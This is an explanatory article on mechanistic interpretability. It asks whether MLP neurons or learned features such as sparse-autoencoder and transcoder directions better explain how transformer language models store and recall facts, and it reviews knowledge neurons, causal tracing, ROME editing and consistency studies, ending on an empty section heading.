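# Features or neurons as the unit for studying factual knowledge in language models

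## Facts, neurons and features: what the question means

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token of a text, where a token is a word or part of one. Training on large amounts of text also gives the model factual knowledge. For example, after the words "The capital of Texas is", a capable model assigns most of the probability to "Austin". Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to break neural networks down into components people can understand. To study how a network stores and retrieves a fact, they need a unit of analysis. Some analyse neurons, which are part of the network as built. Others analyse features, which are directions in the space of the network's internal states. These directions are usually learned by a separately trained network.

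Researchers disagree about whether neurons or features explain factual recall better. Some of the disagreement comes from vocabulary, since "neuron", "feature" and "better" each have several meanings in the literature.

### How a transformer handles a fact

A fact, in this context, is a triple of a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Paris, is in the country, France). The country is one attribute of Paris and the continent is another. Theoretical work on storage uses a leaner version. Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, treat a set of facts as a map from keys to values, for instance from countries to capitals, with a vector k for each key and a vector v for each value. A component g stores the set if, for every key, its output matches the right value better than any wrong one:

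⟨g(k), v(right)⟩ > ⟨g(k), v(wrong)⟩

The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. This definition covers only g's inputs and outputs and leaves open how g is organised inside. Neurons and features are two ways of describing that organisation.

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and a feed-forward part, or MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each position separately. Each part adds its output to the vector rather than replacing it, so the vector at any depth is the original token vector plus everything earlier parts added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running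 sum the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own and through which all layers exchange information.

Research on facts has concentrated on the MLPs, which hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. An MLP layer multiplies the residual-stream vector x by an input matrix A, applies a nonlinear function σ to each entry of the result separately, and multiplies by an output matrix B:

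h = σ(Ax)

MLP(x) = Bh

ReLU, the simplest choice of σ, sets negative entries to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Many recent models use a gated version, h = (Ax) ⊙ σ(Gx) in the notation of *MLPs are Hebbians* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026). A second input matrix G produces a gate for every entry, and ⊙ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry.

In both versions, one entry of h is one MLP neuron. Its row of the input matrix (or matrices) determines what activates it, and its column of B is the vector it adds to the residual stream when it is active. A neuron can therefore be read as a small memory, with a row that matches "capital of Texas", for example, and a column that pushes the output towards "Austin". The "knowledge neurons" of early localisation studies rest on this reading. A typical layer has about four times as many neurons as the residual stream has entries.

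### Three things called neurons

In papers on this subject, "neuron" may mean an entry of the MLP's hidden vector h, an entry of the MLP's output Bh, or an entry of the residual stream (a residual coordinate). Only the entries of h have special status in the architecture.

Suppose we rotate the residual stream by multiplying every matrix that writes into it by a rotation R, and every matrix that reads from it by the inverse of R. The residual coordinates change, but the model's predictions stay the same because the two changes cancel (layer normalisation complicates this slightly). Elhage and colleagues therefore say that the residual stream has no privileged basis. The architecture gives no reason to expect coordinate 17 to mean more than any other direction in the same space. The MLP's output is added to the stream, so it rotates too, and its coordinates are just as arbitrary.

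This does not work for the hidden vector, because σ acts on each entry separately. For example, with two neurons, ReLU turns the input (1, −1) into (1, 0). If the input is first rotated by 45 degrees, it becomes (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). Because the axes affect the result, there is an incentive for meaningful directions to line up with them. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, typically reserve the word "neuron" for axes like these. They also warn that the incentive does not guarantee alignment, and that features often fail to line up with neurons.

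In large transformers, a few residual coordinates take values up to 20 times those of any other, which should not happen if the coordinates are arbitrary. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah reproduced this effect in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (2023), using a model with 200 million parameters, where a typical layer had 20 to 60 such outliers among 1,280 coordinates. They ruled out layer normalisation and rounding error as causes. They then trained models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the layers. These models performed just as well, and the extreme values disappeared from the stream.

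Their provisional explanation was Adam, a standard training algorithm that rescales the update to each parameter separately and so treats the axes as special. A follow-up post on LessWrong, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, contrasts it with plain stochastic gradient descent. Rotating the parameters before training and rotating them back afterwards doesn't change the model that gradient descent produces, but it does change the one Adam produces. Residual coordinates can therefore be unusual in practice, but this looks like a side effect of training that the model can work without.

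What counts as a "neuron" can decide how neurons compare with features. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that earlier work on circuits (small sets of units that account for a behaviour) had compared learned features with coordinates of the MLP output. On a test of subject-verb agreement, circuits of actual MLP neurons were about a hundred times smaller than circuits of those coordinates, which are such a weak baseline that almost any alternative would look good against them.

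### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Many neurons are hard to understand, even in a privileged basis, because they are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

One explanation is superposition, in which a model stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that can be *nearly* at right angles grows exponentially with n. Because the directions overlap, an active feature makes others look slightly active too, which is called interference. If each feature is absent from most inputs, overlapping features are rarely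 active together, and a nonlinearity can filter out much of the interference.

An example with two neurons and three facts shows the mechanism. Fact A has the activity pattern (1, 0), fact B has (0, 1), and fact C has (0.71, 0.71), where 0.71 stands for 1/√2, so that all three patterns have length 1. Neuron 1 is active for A and C, and neuron 2 for B and C. Switching off neuron 1 erases A, leaves B intact, and reduces C to (0, 0.71), a weaker copy of B's pattern. Removing A this way therefore also damages C, and switching off neuron 2 would not remove C alone either.

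The same activity can also be described in terms of patterns. The state (0.71, 0.71) is either one unit of C, or 0.71 units of A plus 0.71 units of B. The amounts total 1 in the first description and about 1.4 in the second. A rule that prefers the smaller total picks C, and the experimenter can then subtract C from that state without changing neuron 1 on inputs where A is active. But if A and B really did occur together at 0.71 each, the state would be identical and the rule would still pick C, so the rule works only to the extent that such coincidences are rare.

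However, neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. Bricken and colleagues describe a toy network with one on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the average loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires for two, the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. Training on next-token prediction therefore favours a neuron that fires for two features, even though the network has no superposition.

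Some neurons are also quite specific. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) reports MLP neurons, mostly in early layers, that activate consistently for a single entity. In Qwen2.5-7B, suppressing one of them removed recall about its entity and left recall about others intact. The causal evidence varied across model families, so the result does not show that neurons are a good unit in general, but it does show that some individual neurons correspond to particular entities.

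### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) applies the cheap-description rule to the states of a real network. Its input is an activation vector x, which may be the hidden vector of an MLP layer or the residual stream at some depth. It computes a list of feature activations f and uses them to rebuild the vector as x̂:

f = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Df + b

E is the encoder matrix, D is the decoder matrix, and b and c are learned offsets. Each column of D is the direction of one feature, and the matching entry of f is the amount of that direction in the sum. In the version of Bricken and colleagues, training minimises a loss with two terms:

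loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term measures reconstruction error, the part of the activation that the SAE does not reproduce. The second is the penalty from the two-neuron example, and λ sets its weight. All directions have length 1, because otherwise the SAE could make the penalty vanish by using long directions with tiny activations. Later SAEs often replace ReLU with other functions, but the outline is the same.

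The features learned at one place in a model form a feature dictionary, whose size the experimenter chooses. For a layer of 512 neurons, Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activation vectors. The training loss does not measure whether features correspond to facts or how later layers use the vector, so a dictionary that reconstructs the activity faithfully may still split it in ways the model does not. But because training does not use the features' effects on the model's output, those effects can serve as an independent check.

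A transcoder has almost the same form and a different target. It takes the MLP's input and learns to predict the MLP's output:

z = ReLU(Ex + c)

T(x) = Dz + b

loss = ‖MLP(x) − T(x)‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

An SAE describes a model's activations, while a transcoder replaces an MLP's computation with a wider, sparser approximation. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda wanted such a replacement because an SAE feature typically combines very many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. To trace how a feature before an MLP affects a feature after it, a researcher has to follow all those neurons, and the result applies only to the input being traced.

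If a feature for Polish surnames activates a later feature in one sentence, we can't tell from that sentence alone whether English surnames would activate the later feature too. By contrast, the direct connection between two transcoder features in different layers has a fixed strength, which is the inner product of the earlier feature's decoder direction and the later feature's encoder direction. Only the earlier feature's activation changes from input to input. But this fixed strength is a property of the transcoders, which are substitutes for the original layers. Even when a transcoder's output closely matches the original layer's, the layer may compute that output differently.

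### Properties of the input and directions in the model

The word "feature" is at least as ambiguous as "neuron". It can mean a property of the input, such as the text being about a city in Texas, as in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024). In work with SAEs, it usually means a direction in activation space. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists neurons, linear directions and circuit components as things called features, and attributes the ambiguity to real disagreement about the right level of analysis.

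In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions of a feature and were not fully satisfied with any. The first, any function of the input, includes arbitrary mixtures such as "cat plus car". The second, any property humans understand, excludes things like a chemical structure that a protein-folding network finds before chemists do. They settled for the third, properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and conceded that it is slightly circular. It also defines features in terms of neurons, the unit they are being compared with here.

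A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a network's activations, can detect a property of the input even when the network has no separate direction for it. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, discusses a code with one neuron for each combination of shape and colour. A probe can detect "red" in this code by adding up the neurons for red circles, red squares and so on, but Olah sees no reason to say that the code has a "red" feature. A probe for "is in Texas" could likewise succeed on a network that stores each city separately.

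Several recent definitions therefore add a causal condition. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, requires a feature's activation to predict the concept and be causally relevant to it. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) adopts a similar pair of conditions from Freiesleben: the part of the model must activate when the concept is in the input, and manipulating that part must change the concept's role in the prediction. A direction that meets both conditions may still be one of several that encode the concept. In the review's example, a single direction can steer a model towards or away from refusing a request, although the model may encode refusal across many layers and components.

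Two kinds of manipulation recur in the experiments on facts.

- Ablation sets a unit to zero, or to its average value over many inputs, to see what the model loses. If the probability of "France" after "Paris is in the country of" collapses, the unit contributed to that answer.
- An interchange intervention gives a unit the value it would have had on another input and checks whether the output changes as predicted. If a unit carries the country of a city, then copying its value from a sentence about Tokyo into the sentence about Paris should change the answer from "France" to "Japan".

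The interchange is the more demanding test, because there are many more ways to break an answer than to turn it into a particular other one. Neither manipulation settles what features are. Bricken and colleagues said they were agnostic about whether models in some fundamental sense consist of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

### The counting argument

One argument for features can be made without intervening on the model. Gemma-2 2B, a small open model from Google, has 26 layers with 9,216 MLP neurons each, about 240,000 in total, and it seems to store more facts than that. If so, single neurons must serve several facts, and a dictionary with more units than the layer has neurons might separate those facts. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) use this argument to motivate *The Knowledge Microscope*, whose experiments favour features. They compare the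 number of neurons with the roughly 2 trillion tokens in the model's training data.

The comparison with tokens is poor because the number of tokens measures the length of the training text, much of which states no fact, and well-known facts recur many times. Taken literally, the comparison would also count against features, because Chen and colleagues used 4 × 9,216 features per layer in most of their experiments, or just under a million across the 26 layers.

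Information theory gives a better count. A layer that can store any assignment of V possible values to K keys must distinguish V^K assignments, which takes K log₂ V bits, or about 1,530 bits for 200 countries and 200 candidate capitals. If each parameter holds a fixed number of bits, the number of parameters must grow at least in proportion to K log V. Dugan and colleagues cite several studies in which trained language models store facts at this optimal rate.

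The limit therefore applies to parameters, and each neuron has many of them. If the residual stream has width d, a neuron has 2d weights in a plain MLP and 3d in a gated one. In the experiments of *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (2024), the number of associations that a small trained MLP could store grew in proportion to the number of neurons times d. A scheme with a private neuron for each fact would use thousands of weights to store a few dozen bits, and Garcia and colleagues note that such schemes fall short of the optimal rate.

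The argument is right that a model can hold more facts than it has neurons, which rules out one neuron per fact. But small groups of neurons could still be good units, because combinations of neurons can encode far more items than there are neurons. As Olah notes, four on-off neurons have 16 joint states and can distinguish 16 items. More generally, the number of items grows exponentially with the number of neurons, provided that the items do not have to appear together and that a nonlinearity is available to read them out. Having more facts than neurons also does not show that the directions an SAE learns are the right units.

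Garcia and colleagues constructed an MLP by formula that shows the count does little to settle the question. Its two input matrices contain random numbers, and its output matrix is a sum with one term per fact. Every neuron helps store every fact and none has a meaning of its own, yet the layer stores facts at the optimal rate. Retrieving a fact returns the right value plus cross-talk from all the others, which is harmless as long as F log F is small compared with m × d, where F is the number of facts and m the number of neurons. A dictionary with one direction per fact could separate the facts in such a layer, but it would only list them and explain little. Trained models need not look like this, and the neurons that respond to a single entity suggest that at least some do not.

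### What "better unit" could mean

The claim that features are a better unit than neurons combines several claims, which different experiments test. Features could do better than neurons on one and worse on another.

- Features may have a stronger causal effect, so that ablating a few of them disturbs a factual answer more than ablating as many neurons does. The comparison is fair only if both sit at the same place in the model, since the residual stream contains the contributions of every earlier layer and an MLP neuron belongs to just one.
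- They may separate facts more cleanly. In the two-neuron example, subtracting C as a feature spares A, which no ablation of a neuron can do. For real facts, the test is whether someone can change the country of a city and leave its continent and language alone.
- Circuits of features may be smaller, meaning that fewer units suffice to reproduce the behaviour. Here the reconstruction error needs watching, because a small circuit that leans on a large unexplained remainder has explained less than its size suggests.
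- People may find features easier to interpret. A good description of a unit should predict when it will activate on new text, and researchers often have a language model make that prediction.
- A unit should also be stable, in the sense that it turns up again when someone repeats the analysis. Neurons start with an advantage here, since they stay fixed for a given model, while a dictionary can change with its size, its training data and its random starting point.
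- Finally, a unit may be useful for changing the model's weights, for example to correct or erase a fact. A neuron has its own row and column of weights to edit. An SAE feature has none in the original model, so an editor must first translate it into a change to weights that many other features share.

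## Localisation experiments: facts traced to neurons and layers

### MLP layers as memories

In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) tested the idea that an MLP neuron acts as a small memory. They compared an MLP layer's formula with that of an older design, the neural memory, which matches an input against a list of keys and returns a weighted average of the values attached to them. If each neuron's row of A is treated as a key and its column of B as a value, the two formulas differ only in that the weights must add up to one in a neural memory but not in an MLP.

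"Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories" tested what the keys match, using ten randomly chosen neurons from each layer of a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. For each neuron, graduate students looked for patterns that recurred in at least three of the 25 training passages that activated it most. They found at least one pattern for every neuron and 3.6 on average. In layers 1 to 9, most patterns were shallow, such as passages ending in the word "substitutes". In higher layers, more patterns concerned meaning, such as passages about television shows. A single neuron's patterns can be related in meaning. For example, one neuron that the paper annotates in full responds to passages ending in "press" and to passages about the news media.

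The values were harder to interpret. The researchers used the model's output matrix to turn each column of B into a ranking of the vocabulary, then checked whether the top-ranked token was the one that followed the passage that most activated the neuron. In layers 1 to 10, the two tokens almost never matched. In the upper layers, the match rate rose to 3.5%, far above chance (0.0004%), but most neurons still had no match.

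A layer's output also usually combines hundreds of neurons, even if people can describe each one. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's 4,096 neurons. In at least 68% of cases, the top token of the layer's summed output differed from every individual neuron's top token. The exceptions often involved very common words like "the", or inputs of fewer than five tokens. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still defends the per-neuron reading and, as its title says, puts its interpretability close to that of SAEs.

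### Knowledge neurons

Geva and colleagues studied text patterns of all sorts. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, applied the idea to facts. They worked with BERT, a model trained to fill in blanks, and gave it prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is ___". For each MLP neuron at the position of the blank, they computed an attribution score with a method called integrated gradients:

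Attr(hᵢ) = h̄ᵢ ∫₀¹ P′(α h̄ᵢ) dα

Here h̄ᵢ is the neuron's actual activation, P(h) is the probability of the right answer when the neuron has activation h, and P′ is the derivative of P. The formula adds up the changes in probability as the activation rises gradually from zero to h̄ᵢ. Since only one activation varies, the integral equals P(h̄ᵢ) − P(0), the probability lost when that neuron alone is switched off. Dai and colleagues approximated the integral in 20 steps.

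A neuron with a high attribution score might respond to the wording rather than the fact, so "Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers" computes scores for several wordings of each fact. For each wording, it keeps the neurons that score at least a fifth of the maximum, and from these it keeps the ones shared by more than 70% of the wordings. It then moves the 70% threshold up or down until the average number of neurons per fact is between two and five. The paper's figure of 4.13 knowledge neurons per fact is therefore largely a product of the procedure, and is weak evidence of how compactly BERT stores facts.

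Pairs of facts with the same relation shared 1.23 neurons on average, compared with 0.09 for pairs with different relations. The neurons traced to a fact were also more active on web texts that mentioned both its subject and object (0.485 on average) than on texts retrieved for the subject alone (0.019).

Setting a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. For a comparison group of neurons chosen only for being highly active, the changes were −1.5% and −1.3%. The direction of the main result is unsurprising, because the score had selected neurons whose removal lowers the probability. The size of the drop matters more, because on average about 70% of the probability remained after the neurons that supposedly expressed the fact were set to zero.

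Dai and colleagues also tried to change facts by editing each knowledge neuron's column of B. They subtracted the old answer's embedding and added eight times the new answer's embedding. The new answer became BERT's top prediction for 34.4% of the facts, compared with none when they made the same edit to random neurons.

### Causal tracing

Dai and colleagues found BERT's knowledge neurons mostly in the top layers, but they looked only at the masked token's position. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues searched every token position of GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that predicts the next token. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times.

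1. In the clean run, the model reads a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", and the experimenters record all its internal states.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens ("The Space Needle"), which usually makes the model lose the answer "Seattle".
3. In the restored run, they repeat the corrupted run but overwrite one state, at one token and one layer, with its clean value. The rest of the computation continues from there.

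Two differences summarise the outcome:

total effect = P(clean) − P(corrupted)

indirect effect = P(restored) − P(corrupted)

A state with a large indirect effect carries information that can restore the answer. The method resembles an interchange intervention, but it copies the state from a clean run of a sentence into a noised run of the same sentence. It therefore shows that a state helps to recover "Seattle", but not whether the corresponding state from a sentence about the Eiffel Tower would produce "Paris".

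Over 1,000 facts, the noise reduced the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state at the last token of the subject, at layer 15 of 48, recovered 8.7 points. States just before the answer also had large effects, as expected, but the early site in the middle of the sentence was a new finding. When Meng and colleagues restored only the MLP contributions at that site, the effect peaked at 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. When they held the MLPs at the last subject token in their corrupted state, restoring the stream at the lowest layers no longer had any effect, so these layers depended on the MLPs above them to retrieve the fact.

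From this, Meng and colleagues proposed that middle MLP layers take in a representation of the subject and add its memorised properties to the residual stream, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt. To test the idea they developed Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which writes a new fact into the output matrix B of one MLP layer. ROME treats B as a memory that maps a key k to a value v. The key is the layer's whole hidden vector h at the last subject token, averaged over several contexts, and the value is an output vector optimised to produce the new answer. The edited matrix is

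B_new = B + u (C⁻¹k)ᵀ, with u = (v − Bk) / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

where C records how hidden activations vary together in ordinary text. Multiplying B_new by k gives exactly v. For any other key k′, the output changes by u times kᵀC⁻¹k′, which is small if the two keys have little in common once C has discounted the patterns that many inputs share.

As Meng and colleagues note, the "key" in ROME is a pattern of activity across all the neurons of a layer, whereas for Geva and colleagues it was one neuron's row of weights. Meng and colleagues localise a fact to a layer and a token position, and use a direction within that layer. In that respect ROME is closer to a feature-level account than to knowledge neurons, although the direction represents a particular subject and no one trained a dictionary to find it.

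"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" tests ROME on CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements that the edits try to make a model adopt. On GPT-2 XL, ROME made the new answer more probable than the true one in 100% of cases, and in 96.4% when the prompt was reworded. For similar subjects, which the edit should leave unchanged, the true answer remained more probable in 75.4% of cases, close to the unedited model's 78.1%. Editing through knowledge neurons made the new answer more probable in only 28.7% of cases on the original prompts, not far above the unedited model's 22.2%. This is weak evidence against neurons as units, because the two methods also differ in where they edit and in how they choose the vector to write.

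### Recall in three steps

Causal tracing shows where a state matters, but it shows less about how the model gets from the subject to the answer. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied how information moves between positions in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J (6 billion parameters), using about 1,200 prompts per model, all of which the model completed correctly. Since this movement depends on attention, they blocked the last position from attending to chosen earlier positions, across several consecutive layers at a time, and measured how far the probability of the answer fell.

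Blocking attention to the subject in the middle-to-upper layers cut the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other tokens, which express the relation, cut it by 35% to 45%, with the effect in earlier layers. These results and experiments on each stage led to a three-step account of how the model recalls a fact.

First, early MLP layers enrich the subject by adding many of its attributes to the residual stream at its last token. The researchers measured this by projecting the stream onto the vocabulary, taking the top 50 tokens, and calculating what proportion occurred in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. For "Iron Man", the top tokens included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". The proportion rose to nearly 50% in the upper layers. Removing the output of ten consecutive early MLP layers reduced it by about 88%, while removing attention's output reduced it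 by less than 30%. When the subject comes first, the model retrieves these attributes before the relation appears, so some may be irrelevant to the sentence.

Information about the relation then moves to the last position, and attention from that position extracts the matching attribute from the enriched subject representation. In 68.2% of prompts to GPT-2 XL, at least one attention layer wrote an update whose top token was the final answer, while at least one MLP layer did so in 31.3%. The answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's own representation, so extraction involves more than copying the top-ranked token.

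Attention layers also seem to store some of the facts. In 30.2% of the extraction events in GPT-2 XL, the weights of an attention head (one of the parallel units in an attention layer) mapped a token of the subject to the answer. These mappings were spread over 150 heads. The projections onto the vocabulary are approximate, especially in early layers, so the figures for stored attributes are rougher than those for blocked attention. A later study of athletes and their sports took up the open question of how the MLPs perform the enrichment.

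### Answers as sums

*Summing Up the Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) found a looser process than the three-step account suggests, where the relation selects the right attribute in a single lookup. The paper mainly studied Pythia-2.8b, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, using direct logit attribution. A logit is the score a model gives a possible next token before converting scores to probabilities. Direct logit attribution calculates each component's direct contribution to a logit separately, which is possible because the final logits are an approximately linear function of the residual stream, and the stream is a sum. Chughtai and colleagues also split each attention head's contribution by the tokens it came from.

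For the prompt "The Colosseum is in the country of", four mechanisms raised the score of "Italy".

- Subject heads read from "Colosseum" and promote its attributes, such as "Italy" or "Rome".
- Relation heads read from "country of" and promote many countries, with no preference for the right one.
- Mixed heads do both.
- MLPs at the last position also promote many countries, regardless of the subject.

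Each mechanism alone is usually too weak or not specific enough, but all of them boost "Italy". The paper gives a smaller example of this principle, a circuit that detects multiples of 6. It adds 1 if a number is divisible by 2 and 1 if it is divisible by 3, then subtracts 1.5. Only numbers divisible by both end up above zero, though neither test alone detects multiples of 6.

Subject heads often promote facts about the subject that are irrelevant to the question. Given "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one of them still promotes "basketball". The evidence comes from a small, hand-written set of prompts, limited to cases where the right answer was among the model's top ten tokens. Within that set, the finding changes what to expect from a search for the unit of a fact, because a component can be important for an answer without representing it. Removing one component may also leave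 the others contributing enough for the model to give the same answer.

Some of the knowledge neurons may have encoded only the type of answer, such as a country, rather than the specific fact. Dai and colleagues examined the position of the answer, which is where MLPs in Pythia promote all answers of the right type. Facts with the same relation shared 1.23 neurons on average, which fits this reading, but each fact had about four neurons, so the reading would explain only some of them.

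### The best place to edit

If tracing finds where a model stores a fact, edits should work best there. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this prediction on individual facts in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*. They took 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly, measured the tracing effect at several layers for each, and applied ROME at the same layers. They measured success mainly by how much the edit raised the probability of the new answer, as a share of the possible increase.

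Tracing effect and edit success were almost unrelated. At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, their correlation was −0.13. A regression on the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. Many facts appeared to be stored outside the layers that editors usually target, but editing the usual layers still changed them.

ROME's average success was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editors, including ordinary fine-tuning with a limit on the size of the changes, and other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across these combinations, the layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, leaving much of it unexplained. Tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points, in an artificial task built to resemble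 tracing, where the edited model had to give the right answer to the noised prompt.

Meng and colleagues had reported that tracing and editing both pointed to the middle layers. However, they compared averages over many facts, which can match even when the two methods point to different layers for individual facts. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact and some happen to do so. Because every layer adds to the same residual stream, an edit at one layer can override what others contributed. On this view, tracing may correctly locate the information without showing where to intervene.

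### Grammar, synonyms and reversed facts

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, tested whether these methods find anything specific to facts. They ran the knowledge-neuron search in BERT on grammatical agreement between determiners, such as "this" or "these", and the nouns that follow. The search found two neurons across 283 determiner-noun pairs. It found one for every pair with "these" or "those", and the other for 93% of pairs with "this" and 75% of pairs with "that". Both neurons were in the same top layers as the neurons for facts and were about as localised.

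Switching off the plural neuron made plural determiners less likely, including some that hadn't been used to find it, such as "both" and "several". It also lowered the probability of "scattered", which can precede a singular noun but usually precedes a plural one. Niu and colleagues concluded that the neuron tracks which words tend to occur together. But in the agreement tests they report, suppression changed the model's choice in at most 5.2% of cases. They also cite an evaluation by Yao and colleagues in which knowledge-neuron edits to facts succeeded between 1.66% and 47.86% of the time, depending on the model and dataset.

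ROME passed the usual tests of reliability but did much worse on two new ones. After an edit that changed Canada's capital to Rome, GPT-2 XL completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but still completed "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada". After an edit that changed the treatment for a toothache from a dentist to a lawyer, its output for "tooth pain" was still a dentist. Niu and colleagues interpret such results as showing that MLP weights hold "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge.

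The synonym test supports this better than the reversal test does. Meng and colleagues had already noted that ROME's edits work in one direction and that reversing a fact takes a second edit. Models trained normally have the same limitation, known as the reversal curse. Training them on "A is B" generally doesn't teach them "B is A". Chughtai and colleagues argue that one-way mechanisms for retrieving B from A would produce this limitation. An edit that fails to reverse may therefore be quite similar to a fact the model learned in training. The result on grammar shows only that the search would have found a few neurons for many things that are not facts, so neurons may still play a part in facts.

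### One fact in several wordings

Dai and colleagues had assumed that different wordings of a fact share its true knowledge neurons and had discarded the rest as noise. Chen and Cao, who later wrote *The Knowledge Microscope*, examined what that filter removed. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, identified neurons separately for each wording and computed a consistency score:

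score = (neurons found for at least two wordings) / (neurons found for any wording)

This measure is lenient, since it counts a neuron as shared even if most wordings don't use it. Yet 77% of facts in LLaMA3-8b, 55% in LLaMA2-7b and 42% in GPT-2 fell below the consistency threshold under all three search methods. These percentages depend on the threshold, but the scores themselves are low. In LLaMA3-8b, the facts classed as consistent averaged only 0.16 to 0.19, and the inconsistent ones averaged 0.03.

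Edits failed in the same pattern. The researchers erased the weights of the neurons found for one wording of a fact and scored the effect on its other wordings, with 1 meaning complete success. In LLaMA3-8b, the score was 0.04 for inconsistent facts and 0.30 for consistent ones. Erasing the neurons for all wordings together raised the 0.04 to 0.40, but the score for leaving unrelated facts alone dropped from 0.90 to 0.50, and perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose by 105%.

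Chen and colleagues propose that neurons are associated with a query and that attention selects the ones a given wording needs. Alternatively, two wordings might activate different neurons whose combined outputs point in the same direction. The model would then represent the fact consistently, and only the neuron-level description would vary. The consistency score can't distinguish these cases because it compares lists of neurons, not what those neurons write to the residual stream.

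### Relations, and other model families

More recent work has looked for neurons tied to a relation instead of a single fact. *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) studies 12 relations in the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2, and selects neurons whose activation correlates with prompts about one relation, such as the chief executive of a company. It describes these neurons as cumulative, because many contribute together, and versatile, because relations can share them. It also describes interference, where some neurons for one relation seem to make the model worse at handling another. The first property fits the additive account, and the other two would be expected of polysemantic units. However, a neuron chosen by correlation may track the wording or topic of the prompts as well as the relation.

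The emphasis on MLPs may not apply to all models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) repeated the causal analysis across model families. It confirmed that early MLP layers are important in GPT-type models, but found that factual recall depended more on attention in Qwen-based models. This seems to conflict with the finding that suppressing one neuron in Qwen2.5-7B removed recall about one entity. Both results could hold if early MLP neurons identify the entity and attention does much of the later work of recall, though neither study establishes this.

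### Which failures a different unit could repair

Some of these failures look like the result of dividing the network into the wrong units. If a fact corresponds to a pattern over hundreds of neurons, suppressing four of them should weaken the fact but leave it mostly intact, as in BERT. Erasing every neuron that any wording uses should damage other facts, as in LLaMA3-8b. A feature that captures the whole pattern could avoid both problems. Using features might also reduce the differences between wordings. A simple test would be to compute Chen and colleagues' score for features and for neurons at the same layer, with the same number of units selected. If features score no higher, the variation comes from how the model handles the wordings.

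Using features would still leave a gap between reading a fact and editing it. A dictionary trained on activations describes information present at some point in the computation, which is also what causal tracing measures. Finding a "France" feature at layer 15 doesn't show which weights put it there or which layer is best to edit, so using a feature-based editor such as FeatureEdit requires working that out separately. Several mechanisms would also still contribute to one answer. Switching off the feature that carries "Italy" from the Colosseum leaves the relation heads promoting countries, including Italy. Models would also still recall some facts in only one direction, because "Ottawa is the capital of" starts from a different subject than a prompt about Canada and may use a different route.

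Whether features capture what attention contributes depends partly on where researchers place the dictionary. Features of an MLP layer miss whatever attention heads retrieve, just as MLP neurons do, while features of the residual stream can include it but don't show which component supplied it. The "scattered" problem could persist wherever the dictionary is placed. If a score ranks units by how much they raise the probability of a plural noun, it will select features that track common word pairs as readily as it selected the neuron.

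## Reverse engineering: one fact lookup taken apart, and whether it contains features

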